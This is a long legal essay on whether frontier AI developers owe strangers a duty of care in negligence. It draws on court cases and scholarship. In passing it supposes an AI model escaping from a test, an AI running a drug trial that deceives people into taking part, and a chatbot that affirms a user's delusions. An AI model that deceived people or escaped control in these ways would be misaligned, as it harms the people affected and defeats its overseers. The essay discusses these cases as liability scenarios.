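*Kuciemba* is harder to distinguish when someone uses a model to start an epidemic than when a model escapes from a test. Nearly every employer in California would have had the duty that the court refused to impose, and even careful employers could not have kept out a virus that was spreading everywhere. Only a handful of companies train frontier models, and the one whose model escaped would have controlled the danger at its source, which should make a court more willing to recognise a duty. The epidemic would look much more like *Kuciemba*,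 since almost anyone might sue and few could say how they had caught the disease.

### Words and information

Most of what people get from a chatbot is text, and American law is lenient toward people who publish text that turns out to be wrong. "Negligent AI Speech: Some Thoughts About Duty" (*Journal of Free Speech Law*, 2023), by Jane Bambauer, who teaches tort and free speech law at the University of Florida, is the best-known scholarly argument for limiting the duty on this ground. The essay begins with the observation that careless speech has always been very common, since people constantly give each other bad advice. The public internet made such speech easier to see, and courts and scholars have spent three decades adjusting the rules to it.

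James (2023), in *Negligent AI Speech*, quotes Bambauer's conclusion that courts should probably start by presuming that, for the purposes of tort duties, AI output is like Google search results or mass media products. This is more cautious than saying that AI developers have no duty, because a presumption can be rebutted and Bambauer is writing about a model's output rather than what happens when the model gets out of a laboratory.

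The presumption would still help developers a great deal, because publishers have very limited duties to their readers. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people ate wild mushrooms they had picked after a reference book identified them as safe, and both needed liver transplants. They claimed that the publisher should have checked the book, but a federal appeals court, applying California law, found no such duty. The Free Speech Center's *How Does the First Amendment Govern Liability for AI* quotes the court's reasoning that the threat of liability "could seriously inhibit those who wish to share thoughts and theories".

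Courts have treated games similarly. Rinkerman (2026), in *New Trends in Potential Liabilities of Generative AI Developers and Providers*, describes *Wilson v. Midway Games* (2002), in which a mother claimed the video game *Mortal Kombat* had inspired a player to stab her son. The judge dismissed her product liability claim because the alleged harm came from the game's expressive ideas, which are not a product.

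The First Amendment can restrict tort suits as well as government censorship, because an order to pay damages can discourage speech as effectively as a fine. A developer can therefore argue that state law gives it no duty over its model's output, and that the Constitution would forbid such a duty even if state law imposed one. Character Technologies, which runs a chatbot app, has made both arguments in court.

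This reasoning could cover mass physical harm. Suppose a model explains a laboratory technique to a user who then makes a pathogen. A publisher would have a strong defence if the same explanation appeared in its textbook, and the developer would argue that it should be treated no worse.

Salib (2024) gives the most direct reply, arguing that AI outputs are not protected speech because nobody with First Amendment rights is communicating anything when a model produces text. The model has no constitutional rights. Its developer designed it to be able to say almost anything, including many things the developer has never thought of and would not endorse. The user who asked the question is no more the author of the answer than if another person had replied.

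On this view, Bambauer's analogy fits a mushroom guide better than a chatbot, because an author chose every sentence in the guide. Developers can answer that the First Amendment also protects the public's right to receive information, whoever or whatever produced it. Character Technologies relied on that right. The disagreement is therefore partly about whether free speech law exists to protect speakers or audiences, and the mushroom case does not settle it.

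*Winter* itself draws a distinction that claimants can use. Courts had already held the makers of aeronautical charts liable for errors, and the judges in *Winter* explained that a chart is a technical tool, more like a compass than a book about how to use one. They said that software which fails to produce the result it was designed for might be another such tool. A model that calculates a drug dose for a hospital seems much closer to the chart, whereas one that gives a philosophical opinion resembles the book.

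Judge Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, made a related distinction in a suit against Character Technologies over a teenager's suicide. She allowed product liability claims to the extent that they arose from defects in the app rather than from ideas or expressions within it. Bambauer, in *AI, Free Speech, and Duty*, called the opinion important and noted that Conway had refused, at that stage, to treat chatbot output as speech.

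Some scholars take positions in between. *Inevitable Errors*, by Lidsky and Daves, proposes a modified duty for false statements that damage someone's reputation. Developers would have to warn users about made-up answers and keep records for a limited time, so that victims can prove what the model said. A developer that did both would get the lighter treatment that the law gives to distributors of information, such as bookshops. Nina Brown, writing in the same 2023 symposium as Bambauer, prefers to apply product liability to chatbots that defame people. Neither proposal was written with harms such as epidemics or power cuts in mind.

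However courts resolve the dispute over text, the speech argument does little to help a developer whose weights were stolen or whose model escaped from a test. It will cover less of the risk as companies sell more agents, which are models that carry out tasks on a computer instead of only answering questions.

### Software and technical judgment

For decades, software companies have faced far fewer tort suits than car or drug manufacturers. In *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, policy writer Dean Ball describes an "implicit liability wall" around the industry and gives several reasons for it. Most tort law deals with harm in the physical world, which is often hard to connect to an intangible product. Lawyers have struggled to say what standard of care a programmer should meet. Software companies also disclaim liability in the long contracts that users have to accept.

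None of these amounts to a no-duty rule. Contracts do not bind third parties. The uncertain standard of care concerns breach. The lack of physical harm means that many software failures cause only financial loss, for which courts apply separate rules. A model that shut down a water treatment plant would injure people physically, so the main historical reason for the shortage of suits would not apply.

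Ball himself thinks that tort law probably covers AI already. He sees one sign that limits on liability are weakening in the litigation over Snapchat's "speed filter", which let users display how fast they were moving and allegedly encouraged reckless driving. Ball says that courts have found the app's owner, Snap, liable, but the federal appeal he has in mind, *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), only allowed the suit to continue.

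*Maynard v. Snapchat* (2022), a parallel case in Georgia, is more useful on the question of duty. A driver who was allegedly using Snapchat's speed filter at more than 100 miles an hour hit another car. The state's supreme court held that the company's duty to design its product with reasonable care could cover the people in the other car, although they were not users and the product was purely software.

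A more serious argument is that judges and juries are badly placed to evaluate decisions about complicated technology. The California Supreme Court accepted this argument in its August 2026 ruling on Gilead's HIV drugs.

### The Gilead ruling

Gilead Sciences sold TDF, a drug that was effective against HIV but could damage the kidneys and bones. In the early 2000s the company gave a related drug, TAF, to 20 people in a two-week trial. It stopped work on TAF in 2004, resumed in 2010 and won federal approval in 2015, two years before its TDF patent ran out. Patients who had taken TDF claimed that Gilead knew TAF was safer and held it back to protect its profits. Gilead denied this and said the early results had not shown TAF to be better.

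The patients relied only on the general duty of care and did not claim that TDF was defective, so the case directly tested whether that duty goes further than product liability. The California Court of Appeal let the claim proceed in 2024. The supreme court reversed it by six votes to one, ending thousands of claims, according to Fierce Pharma's *Drugmakers don’t have ‘duty to innovate’, California court rules*.

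The court held only that a drug manufacturer has no duty of care to users of a nondefective drug when it decides whether and when to sell an allegedly safer alternative. Groban expresses "substantial doubt" that manufacturers have any broader duty of this sort beyond selling products free of defects, but he leaves the question open. He assumes for the sake of argument that a broader duty might exist, then uses the *Rowland* factors to make an exception to it. The table compares his findings with how the same factors might apply to a frontier developer.

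| *Rowland* factor | Finding in *Gilead* | How it might apply to a frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Foreseeability | Against a duty: early trials cannot establish that a new drug is safer | Favours a duty where developers' own tests have revealed the danger; less clear for abilities that nobody knew of |
| Certainty of injury | No reason for an exception: the patients had physical injuries | The same for bodily injury and damaged property |
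| Closeness of connection | Against a duty: the outcome depended on later trials, regulators and doctors | Close when a model malfunctions, more remote when a user makes his own plans |
| Moral blame | Against a duty: companies often have good reasons for delay | Greater where companies know of a hidden danger, profit from it and skip an affordable safeguard |
| Preventing future harm | Against a duty: it could distort research | Disputed: a duty could encourage safeguards or discourage testing |
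| Burden | Against a duty: years of trials, which Gilead expected to cost about $100 million | Depends on the precaution; leading companies already take many of them |
| Insurance | Against a duty: higher premiums could raise drug prices | Probably helps developers, because the possible harms are so varied |

Guerrero agreed with the result but would have gone further. In her view, California precedent already requires anyone who sues a manufacturer over its product to prove a defect. Justice Leondra Kruger joined Groban's opinion but wrote separately, with two others, to say that she shared Guerrero's scepticism. Gibson Dunn, a law firm that represented industry groups on the winning side, therefore counts four justices sympathetic to a defect requirement in *California Supreme Court Rejects a “Duty to Innovate” for Drug Manufacturers*. The count is accurate, but one of the four was a lower-court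 judge sitting temporarily, so it doesn't predict how the permanent court would vote.

These doubts matter more for AI than the holding does. Ramakrishnan values the general duty because it covers careless conduct even when no product is defective. If California adopted Guerrero's position, a developer that sold a dangerous but properly functioning model might not be liable in negligence to people injured by its use.

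But developers could not rely on that rule in every case. It concerns injuries from the use of a manufacturer's products, so it fits poorly when a model escapes from an internal test or a thief steals the weights. A claimant could also argue that a model with weak safeguards is defective. And a company that relied on a rule for manufacturers would find it awkward to argue, as chatbot companies tend to, that it provides a service and not a product.

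Groban's remarks about juries are easier to apply to AI. He thinks negligence law is "poorly suited to supervise forward-looking decisions" that depend on incomplete and changing clinical data. Jurors who know how things turned out may judge a reasonable decision too harshly. Companies might also avoid preliminary research on safer drugs, because a promising result could later be used as evidence against them.

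A frontier developer could say much the same about deciding when a model is ready for release. Its researchers work with immature tests, which may overstate or understate a model's dangers. If every worrying result could become an exhibit in a lawsuit, the company might test less. This is a real drawback of liability, and probably the best argument developers can take from the case.

But the ruling was about a company that failed to release something. Guerrero calls that failure "no affirmative action", and neither the patients nor the dissent could find an earlier case that imposed liability for it. Most claims against AI developers would concern what a company released, tested or stored. The closest equivalent would be a claim that a developer should have finished and launched a safer model while its existing one was reasonably safe. After *Gilead*, that claim would be unlikely to succeed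 in California.

The drug industry's regulator also mattered to the outcome. Before a company can sell a new drug, the Food and Drug Administration must find substantial evidence that the drug is safe and effective. Groban relied on that system to show how little Gilead could have known in 2004 and to explain why courts did not need to supervise the company's research through negligence law. Frontier developers have no comparable regulator, so if a court refused to impose a duty on them, they would face much less oversight than drug companies do.

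Justice Kelli Evans, the only dissenter, disagreed that drug development is too complicated for a jury. Juries already decide medical malpractice cases, asbestos cases with decades between exposure and illness, and claims of defective drug design. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), therapists argued that nobody could reliably predict which patients would become violent, and the court still required them to use the skill and care of their profession. Groban replied that he didn't doubt juries' ability to handle complex science in ordinary negligence claims. This concession should help people who sue over a careless release, since their claims would look more like ordinary negligence than the one he rejected.

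The California Supreme Court also limited liability in an earlier case, partly to protect innovation. In *Brown v. Superior Court* (1988), it refused to impose strict liability for the design of prescription drugs, in part because companies might abandon useful research. Drug companies remained liable for negligent design and for failing to warn of risks they knew or should have known about. An AI developer could therefore cite *Brown* against strict liability, but the case would be little help against a negligence claim.

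*Gilead* does not settle the law for other industries. Groban notes that the patients' theory could have affected car manufacturers and many others, but he expressly leaves those cases undecided. Gibson Dunn tells technology platforms and medical device companies that the reasoning gives them "arguments by analogy, but not protection", and an AI developer's lawyers could expect the same.

### Leaving it to the legislature

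These arguments rest on the claim that legislatures are better placed than courts to make the rules. A court hears from the parties to a case and anyone else who files a brief. A legislature can hold hearings, consult engineers, cap damages and set up an insurance fund, as Congress did for nuclear power. It also answers to voters for how it balances safety and innovation. On this view, a judge who faces thousands of claims over a new technology should decline to create a duty and wait for lawmakers.

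The argument is less persuasive where a duty already exists. California's legislature made ordinary care the default in section 1714, so a judge who exempts an industry is departing from a statute. Evans makes this point about drugs, and says that *Rowland* "encourages judicial modesty". In states without such a statute, the legislature can still correct the courts whichever way they rule. But until lawmakers intervene, developers have to pay if courts recognise a duty, and victims go without compensation if courts refuse one.

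A court that wanted to exempt developers would also have to define who was exempt and from what. *Kesner* follows the Restatement in allowing no-duty rules only where a court can state a relatively clear, categorical rule. An exemption for "harm caused by AI" would cover both a chatbot's bad cooking advice and a worm that disabled an ambulance service. An exemption for general-purpose models would encourage developers to call every model general-purpose. A court could much more easily exempt text that a user reads and chooses to act on, or a decision not to launch a safer model. Under either rule, a developer would still owe a duty if a model escaped from the developer's own test.

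## The view that the duty exists but restrains developers little

A developer that owes strangers a duty of care still does not have to compensate them for harm if it was careful or if they cannot prove it was careless. In his Noema essay *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil accepts that negligence law applies to frontier developers but argues that a company can comply with it and still release a very dangerous model.

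Weil gives the example of GPT-5, which OpenAI had not yet released when he wrote. He imagines that OpenAI does all the standard fine-tuning, red-teaming and evaluation, but someone then gets round the model's safeguards and uses it to run an enormous internet scam. Weil thinks OpenAI would probably not be liable, even if its engineers knew the safeguards were unlikely to hold, because the victim could not point to a well-established precaution that the company had skipped.

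The victim might argue that OpenAI should not have released the model at all, but Weil doubts that courts would consider this. When an SUV driver hits someone, a court asks whether he was speeding, texting or drunk, not whether he needed such a large car or whether the trip was worth the danger. Weil expects that judges would likewise examine how the company tested and safeguarded its model, but not whether it should have trained and deployed a system that it did not fully understand.

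Weil makes a similar argument about malfunctions in a July 2026 manuscript, which Ramakrishnan discusses at length. He writes that some malfunctions come from "emergent behaviors that current science cannot predict or prevent", so a court could not name any reasonable precaution that the company should have taken. In *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, Hawthorne asks companies that build or use AI agents whether negligence is an adequate framework if reasonable care cannot eliminate the danger to third parties.

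### How courts weigh a precaution

Lawyers often say that a company breaches its duty of care if it omits a precaution that costs less than the harm the precaution could be expected to prevent. If a $1 million test would remove a 1-in-1,000 chance of $5 billion in damage, it prevents $5 million of expected harm, so a company that skips it is careless under this test. Jurors do not have to do this calculation. Under California's standard instruction, they decide how "a reasonably careful person would have acted".

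The possible harm from a frontier model is so large that even expensive precautions can pass this test. A 1-in-10,000 chance of $100 billion in damage is an expected harm of $10 million. But nobody can calculate such a probability with much confidence, so each side's experts could dispute the other's estimate.

This comparison does not require the precaution to be well established, although Weil says it must be. The classic case is *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), in which a tugboat lost its cargo for lack of a working radio receiver. Most tugboats did not have one, but the court still found a breach because a radio cost little compared with the cargo.

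Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, rely on that case to argue that many AI developers may already be in breach. They cite a voluntary framework for managing AI risks from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency. Its 2024 supplement on generative AI recommends that organisations plan how to halt the development or deployment of a system that poses unacceptable risk. Kierans and colleagues think courts would presumably regard this as reasonable practice, given NIST's reputation and the range of people it consulted. AI companies had also mentioned the framework in their voluntary commitments to the White House. Yet many frontier developers did not appear to have a plan for halting such systems.

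The conclusion is less certain than the precedent. Kierans and colleagues allow that some companies may have had unpublished plans. Their evidence about the companies dates from 2024, and California has since required frontier developers to have safety frameworks. NIST leaves organisations free to apply its recommendations as they see fit. A victim would also have to show that a company with a plan would have used it in time, and Weil expects that kind of proof to be hard to find.

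### Choi's professional standard

Choi is more sceptical of the NIST framework. It lists broad values such as safety, privacy and fairness but leaves thresholds to "human judgment", and in it NIST acknowledges that experts do not agree on how to measure these values. He fears that AI developers could end up like software engineers, who have long argued about what counts as reasonable practice, with little evidence that any one approach is safer.

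In some fields where experts disagree, such as medicine and law, courts already judge professionals by the customs of their profession instead of by reasonable care. A doctor who follows a minority school of thought is not negligent merely because most doctors would have done something else. Choi suggests that this standard may suit AI better than reasonable care, because methods change quickly and judges could easily condemn an approach that later turns out well.

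Choi does not regard this as letting the industry regulate itself. Experts would have to testify about what developers do, which would make developers' practices more public. Courts could still find a company liable for something obviously unacceptable. He would like someone to compile a list of the worst practices in AI development, as the Federal Trade Commission and others have begun to do for cybersecurity.

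A professional standard would nevertheless make Weil's complaint more accurate, because victims could no longer rely on *The T.J. Hooper*. If many developers had no plan to halt a dangerous project, Kierans and colleagues' evidence of carelessness would instead show an industry custom, which developers could use as a defence. For now, the default standard is reasonable care. Choi also sees some hope that developers will agree on standards, since they are relatively few and use similar methods.

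### The decision to release a model

Ramakrishnan rejects Weil's claim that negligence law does not cover the decision to release a dangerous model. Economists distinguish how carefully people do something from how much of it they do, and they often say that negligence law controls only the first. On this view, a driver is not negligent for taking a long scenic route to the shops, although he exposes more pedestrians to danger than he needs to. Ramakrishnan replies that releasing a model with a serious remaining danger could count as either too much activity or too little care, and that the second description is more natural.

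Some judges have also been willing to find an activity itself careless. In *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), Pennsylvania's supreme court held that a drug company breaches its duty if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. In *Bolton v. Stone* (1951), an English case about a cricket ball that hit a woman outside the ground, Lord Reid said that if people cannot play cricket somewhere without creating a substantial risk, they should not play there at all. (She lost, because the risk was small.)

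These cases show that a court can consider the decision to release, but they would not make it easy for a victim to win. A general-purpose model is useful to millions of people, so few juries would find it too harmful for anyone to use. An official comment in the Restatement also gives Weil some support. It allows judges to weigh competing social concerns in deciding whether to adopt a no-duty rule when a claimant argues that merely manufacturing a product was negligent.

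Ramakrishnan thinks judges excuse the scenic drive because society accepts the ordinary risks of driving. He sees no similar acceptance of companies that release AI systems despite a significant chance of dangerous behaviour. If a model encouraged a child to kill himself or stole someone's property, he doubts that many judges would keep the case from a jury. He thinks a company that argued it could not reduce the danger would risk punitive damages.

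He has not found a case in which an AI developer answered a claim about such behaviour by saying that nobody could have predicted or prevented it. Developers have said instead that they took reasonable precautions. This only partly answers Weil, who expects companies to avoid liability by showing that they did the standard tests. Ramakrishnan is probably right that a jury could blame a company for releasing a model at all, but it is harder to know how often juries would if the company had been as careful as its competitors.

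### Proving causation and carelessness

A victim who proves that a company skipped a test must also prove that the test would have prevented the harm. The test might have missed the problem, or the company might have seen the result and released the model anyway. In *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, an article forthcoming in the Oregon Law Review, Weil argues that the opacity of AI models will make this difficult to prove. Engineers cannot trace a piece of harmful advice back through the model to a missing test.

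Ramakrishnan replies that courts often relax the proof of causation when the ordinary rule would defeat a whole category of deserving claims. Many judges presume, for example, that a consumer would have heeded a warning that the manufacturer failed to give. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), Judge Guido Calabresi went further, reasoning that if an act is negligent because it makes a certain kind of accident more likely, and that kind of accident happens, a jury may find that the negligence caused it. In a 1962 case, a ship's captain did not try to rescue a crewman who had fallen overboard and had last been seen more than five hours earlier. The court awarded full damages, although there was no proof that a rescue attempt would have saved him.

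Judges are most lenient about causation when they have strong evidence that the defendant was careless. A company that ran every customary test would give them less reason to be lenient, so victims would still need a way to prove breach.

For malfunctions, Ramakrishnan proposes that the model's behaviour alone should be enough to get a claim to a jury. He builds on *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"), an old doctrine that lets jurors infer carelessness from the kind of accident. If a chatbot told a psychotic user that his delusions were true, the victim would not need an engineer to explain what the company did wrong. The jury could infer that the company either failed to look for an obvious danger or found it and released the model anyway. In a stronger version of the proposal, the company would lose unless it proved that it had been careful.

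Courts would have to decide what counts as a malfunction. They could ask whether the behaviour would be a crime or an intentional tort if a person did it, whether it violated clear public expectations of safety, or whether it went against the developer's specific intentions. Ramakrishnan would also accept leaving the term undefined at first, as courts did with "defect" in the early years of product liability.

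He believes that most victims of such egregious behaviour could find evidence of carelessness anyway, given enough time and money. But the expense and uncertainty reduce what they can get in a settlement and may stop some from suing. His proposed rule would therefore help with the problem that concerns Weil, though no court is bound to adopt it. It would do less for victims of misuse, because a model that teaches a future hacker to program has not malfunctioned.

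Because the easier rule doesn't require lawyers to prove carelessness, it gives them less reason to dig up and publicise what a company knew. The resulting harm to a company's reputation can deter it more than the money it has to pay. Ramakrishnan accepts this, but thinks it unfair to make a deserving victim bear extra costs for the public's benefit. Lawyers would still have reason to look for such evidence under the easier rule, since it can lead to larger damages.

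### Strict liability and punitive damages

Weil would rather remove the need to prove carelessness. He wants courts to treat the creation of powerful AI systems that nobody understands as an abnormally dangerous activity, like blasting with dynamite or keeping a pet tiger. A company could not then defend itself by saying it followed best practices, which may not be good enough. If known techniques could not make a model reasonably safe, the threat of liability would give the company a reason to withhold the model until better techniques existed.

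Choi points out that strict liability is most useful when a company knows how to reduce a danger cheaply but needs a reason to do it. If developers do not know how, liability only penalises them for going ahead. Weil might accept this, since he thinks waiting is sometimes the responsible choice.

Weil and Ramakrishnan disagree more sharply about how liability would affect innovation. Weil argues that if the benefits of fast AI development exceed the risks, developers and their customers should be willing to pay for both. Ramakrishnan answers that developers do not collect all the benefits. Weil proposes making up the difference with subsidies, such as grants and prizes. But suppose a user asks for code that he will probably use innocently but might use to attack someone. A company with a large general subsidy would still avoid liability by refusing. Only a subsidy for that capability would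 change its decision, and Ramakrishnan doubts that any legislature will design such a detailed scheme soon.

Strict liability also fails when the damages are too large for the company to pay. Weil gives the example of an AI system that kills a million people. The damages would bankrupt the developer and exceed any plausible insurance, so the company would have no financial reason to prevent harm beyond that scale. After an even larger catastrophe, there might be no working courts.

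Weil's solution is to charge companies for near misses. In his example, an AI system running a drug trial cannot recruit enough participants honestly, so it manipulates people into taking part, and some suffer terrible side effects. The victims can sue for their injuries. But the system has also shown that it will deceive people in ways its makers never intended, and a more capable system with the same tendency might do much greater damage. Weil wants the court to add punitive damages for the uninsurable risk the company took.

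This works only if near misses are much more common than catastrophes. With 1,000 near misses per catastrophe, courts could spread the cost over them and cover a harm up to 1,000 times the largest insurable amount, but with 10 they could cover only 10 times that amount, which might be far too little. Courts would also have to estimate the size of a risk that never materialised, and Weil concedes that researchers still need to develop ways to do so. If near misses prove rare, he would consider requiring government approval of models, much as drugs need approval now.

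### When the harm exceeds a company's assets

Ramakrishnan argues that negligence can deal with bankruptcy better than strict liability. He imagines a company with less than $1 trillion in assets that can release a model in two ways. Each carries a 1% chance of disaster, but the damage would be $1 trillion in one case and $5 trillion in the other. The more dangerous release is also more profitable. Under strict liability, the company loses everything in either disaster, so it may as well choose the larger profit. Under negligence, it might survive a disaster if it chose the safer release and can persuade a jury that it was careful.

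In an invented example with smaller numbers, a developer's model has a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing $100 billion in harm, and a $15 million precaution would halve that chance. The precaution prevents $50 million of expected harm, so a reasonable company would take it. But a company can't lose more than it owns. The table assumes that a court applying negligence law holds the company liable if and only if it skipped the precaution.

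| Company's assets | Rule | Expected liability without the precaution | Expected liability with it | Saving | Worth $15 million to the company? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20 billion | Strict liability | $20 million | $10 million | $10 million | No |
| $20 billion | Negligence | $20 million | Nothing | $20 million | Yes |
| $10 billion | Strict liability | $10 million | $5 million | $5 million | No |
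| $10 billion | Negligence | $10 million | Nothing | $10 million | No |

Under strict liability, taking the precaution only makes a ruinous judgment less likely, while under negligence it also protects the company from liability if the disaster happens anyway. With these numbers, companies with assets between $15 billion and $30 billion would take the precaution under negligence but not under strict liability. Richer companies would take it under either rule, and poorer ones under neither.

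The advantage depends on victims being able to prove their case. If they had only an even chance of winning against a company with $20 billion in assets that skipped the precaution, the company's expected liability would fall to $10 million, and the precaution would no longer pay for itself. Causation would be especially hard to prove, because a precaution that halves the chance of a disaster would have prevented only half of the disasters that happen without it. Victims therefore could not show that it would more likely than not have saved them. Negligence does better in this example only if courts relax the rules on causation, as Ramakrishnan expects them to.

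He adds that a company's lawyers have more influence under a negligence rule than under strict liability, because they can tell managers that better testing and safeguards may save the company from ruin after a disaster. Strict liability would weaken that argument and leave more of the decision about these precautions to business staff and programmers, who may worry less about legal risk.

He is still open to a strict liability rule limited to egregious malfunctions. He accepts that where a company could afford to pay, strict liability might compensate more victims and give the company a stronger reason to take precautions.

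### The incentive not to investigate

Ramakrishnan's more basic worry about relying on lawsuits is that companies may investigate less if the results can be used against them. The court in *Gilead* raised a similar concern. A developer can cite its safety research to show that it was careful, but the research may also help prove that the model caused the injury, or that the company knew of the danger, which could lead to punitive damages.

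Makers of other dangerous products have the same incentive, but regulators can counteract it. The Environmental Protection Agency can require companies to test chemicals, and the federal road safety agency can investigate cars and order recalls. No American regulator has comparable powers over frontier AI, so the public depends heavily on developers to find and disclose the risks of their own models.

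Strict liability would remove the need to prove what a company knew, but only for ordinary compensation. Evidence that the company knew of a danger would still encourage juries to award punitive damages and larger sums for pain and suffering. Weil's plan might make the problem worse in one respect, because a court estimating the uninsurable risk behind a near miss would probably want to see the company's own research.

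The incentive to avoid creating evidence can also affect how a company releases a model. If a criminal uses a model through the developer's website, the company's logs may show what he did, but if he downloads the weights and runs them on his own computer, victims may never be able to prove which model he used. An open release can therefore reduce the developer's legal risk while increasing the danger to everyone else. Under negligence, the company must consider that a jury might find the open release careless. Ramakrishnan notes that strict liability would remove even that restraint.

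He does not think judges or legislators can solve this problem by changing the liability rules. He wants government institutions or neutral outside experts to have the power to make sure developers investigate the risks of their models.

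## Harm done by users and thieves of a model

When someone uses a model to commit a crime, the victim can sue the criminal, but the criminal may be penniless, abroad or impossible to identify. The developer is easier to find and better able to pay. Two old rules bear on whether the victim can sue the developer too, and both appear in a court opinion in CALI's *Duty As a Function of Foreseeability (Socratic Script)*. The first is that everyone must take reasonable care not to expose other people to an unreasonable risk of harm. The second is that people generally need not protect one another from a third party's crimes. Scholars who think developers' duty of care already covers misuse emphasize the first rule, while those who expect courts to limit that duty emphasize the second.

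### Creating a risk or failing to prevent one

The *Restatement (Third)* resolves this conflict mostly in the victim's favour. Under section 19, conduct can be careless because it "foreseeably combines with or permits" someone else's misconduct. Under section 37, a defendant who has not created a risk has no duty, apart from listed exceptions. *Intervening Wrongdoing in Tort* (Goldberg and Zipursky, 2009) shows how much depends on the Restatement's broad idea of creating a risk. A defendant whose own act contributed to the risk owes the general duty, even if other people's acts created the rest of it.

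Under that definition, a developer helps create the risk if it releases a model that makes a crime easier, but not if a user tells the model about a planned crime and gets no help with it.

Goldberg and Zipursky, law professors at Harvard and Fordham, object that this is a recommendation about what the law should be, presented as a description of what it is. Suppose a man cosigns a car loan for a friend he knows is prone to road rage, and the friend injures someone in a fit of it. Or suppose a woman meets a date in a bar where her violent ex-boyfriend sometimes drinks, and the ex-boyfriend attacks the date. Under the Restatement, both the cosigner and the woman could be liable. Yet the Illinois Supreme Court rejected a similar claim against a cosigner in *Zedella v. Gibson* (1995), and the Iowa Supreme Court ruled for the defendant in a case like the second, *Fiala v. Rains* (1994). The Iowa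 court adopted section 7 fifteen years later.

The Restatement is less rigid than these examples suggest, because the comment to section 19 lets judges decline to impose a duty on policy grounds when the defendant was engaged in ordinary commerce. But the cases show that many courts have not treated every contribution to a crime as creating a risk.

In those courts, the outcome often depends on how the judge describes the developer's conduct. Suppose a criminal uses a model to break into a hospital's network. The hospital's lawyers would say that the developer released a model that helps attackers, while the developer's lawyers would say that their client failed to stop a criminal. Both descriptions are accurate, since the developer offered the model to the public and failed to block the criminal's request.

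In *United States v. Stevens* (2008), a case about stolen anthrax, the federal government argued before the Florida Supreme Court that poor security was a mere omission, and that any claimant could relabel an omission as an act. The court disagreed and quoted a leading treatise on torts. A train driver who fails to blow the whistle has done nothing at that moment, but courts treat the failure as careless driving. The distinction between act and omission depends on whether the defendant made the victim's position worse or only failed to improve it.

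By that reasoning, a missing safeguard is part of releasing a model carelessly. The developer's best reply is probably that its model left the victim no worse off, because the criminal could have got the same help from a search engine or a competitor. That is plausible for ordinary programming advice, but much less so for an ability that no other available model has.

### Handguns, fertilizer and car keys

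The leading precedent for limiting liability concerns handguns. In January 1995, relatives of people killed by handguns sued 49 manufacturers in federal court, claiming among other things that the companies had marketed their guns carelessly. The suit also included a claim over Stephen Fox, whom a friend had shot and permanently disabled. According to LexPlug's case summary, *Hamilton v. Beretta U.S.A. Corp*, the gun was never recovered and the friend could not remember how he had got it. A jury still held three manufacturers liable, and the federal appeals court asked New York's highest court whether state law required manufacturers to take care in marketing their guns.

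In *Hamilton v. Beretta* (2001), the New York Court of Appeals held that handgun makers owe crime victims no duty of care in marketing and distribution. In a passage that the law firm Hodgson Russ quotes, the judges said a general duty would create an "indeterminate class of plaintiffs" and an indeterminate class of defendants, whose liability might have little to do with the benefits of controlling illegal guns. The Second Circuit followed that holding in *Hamilton v. Accu-Tek* (2001).

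*Hamilton* resembles a misuse claim against an AI developer in that the product was lawful and a criminal did the shooting. The courts' worry about the number of possible claims would also apply to AI. But the claimants in *Hamilton* could not connect particular manufacturers to particular criminals, and a New York appeals court later distinguished the case on this point in *Williams v. Beemiller*, as the New York Appellate Digest reports. That connection would often be easier to show with a frontier model, because few companies train such models and a company that hosts its own model usually has a record of what the user did. Gun makers also tend to sell through distributors and shops, whereas a developer that hosts a model supplies the criminal directly and can end his access.

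A fertilizer case may be a closer match, because fertilizer, like a general-purpose model, is useful to many people and dangerous in the hands of a few. In *Port Authority v. Arcadian* (1999), the owner of the World Trade Center sued fertilizer manufacturers over the 1993 terrorist bombing. A federal appeals court rejected the suit on grounds of both duty and causation. A developer could argue that it has a stronger position than a gun maker, since chatbots are not designed to injure people.

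The comparison with fertilizer fails when the developer keeps control of its model. A developer that hosts its model can, to some extent, monitor how it is used and block harmful requests, whereas a fertilizer manufacturer cannot see or control what happens to a sack after it leaves the factory. A developer loses most of that control when it publishes the model's weights, so *Arcadian* would probably help developers of open models more.

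Claimants can cite cases on negligent entrustment, a doctrine that makes a person liable for handing a dangerous thing to someone he knows, or has reason to know, is likely to use it dangerously. Goldberg and Zipursky give the example of a man who hands his car keys to a friend he knows to be very drunk. They think no court would deny that this is careless towards anyone the friend runs over.

The doctrine depends on what the supplier knew about the particular person. A company with millions of users knows little about most of them, so it is closer to the car dealer who need not check driving licences. But some developers have started to choose who gets their most dangerous capabilities. Ramakrishnan cites an OpenAI programme from February 2026 that lets people verify their identity to use its models for high-risk cybersecurity work, and lets some researchers apply for invitation-only access.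 A company that carelessly approved a criminal for such a programme would be much more like the man with the car keys.

Ramakrishnan gives a related example in which a developer thinks its new model is too dangerous for the public but gives a copy to a trusted outside tester. A criminal who has infiltrated the tester steals the model, and proper checks on the tester would have prevented the theft. The analogy with entrustment fits this case well because the developer has one recipient to investigate and a strong reason to be careful, but it fits a free public chatbot badly.

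### When a company knows that a user is dangerous

If a company learned of a planned crime to which its model had contributed nothing, it would have no duty to the victim under section 37 unless an exception applied. The most promising exception comes from *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), in which California's supreme court held that therapists can owe a duty to their patients' intended victims.

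A patient told his therapists at a university hospital that he meant to kill Tatiana Tarasoff. The therapists notified the campus police, who questioned him and let him go, and he later killed her. Her parents sued because nobody had warned her. The court held that once therapists determine, or should determine, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence to a reasonably identifiable victim, they must take reasonable care to protect that person. The duty came from the therapists' relationship with the patient, so the parents did not need to show that the therapists had created the danger.

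In *Tarasoff Meets the AI Age*, a Lawfare article, Lior (2026) reports that 29 states now require therapists to warn or protect potential victims, 17 permit them to, and four have recognised neither rule. She would like courts to develop a narrow version of this duty for AI companies. Her main example is an 18-year-old in British Columbia whose ChatGPT account OpenAI suspended in June 2025 over disturbing conversations. OpenAI considered telling the authorities but decided that the evidence did not meet its threshold of an immediate risk of severe physical harm to others. In February 2026 the 18-year-old killed eight other people and herself.

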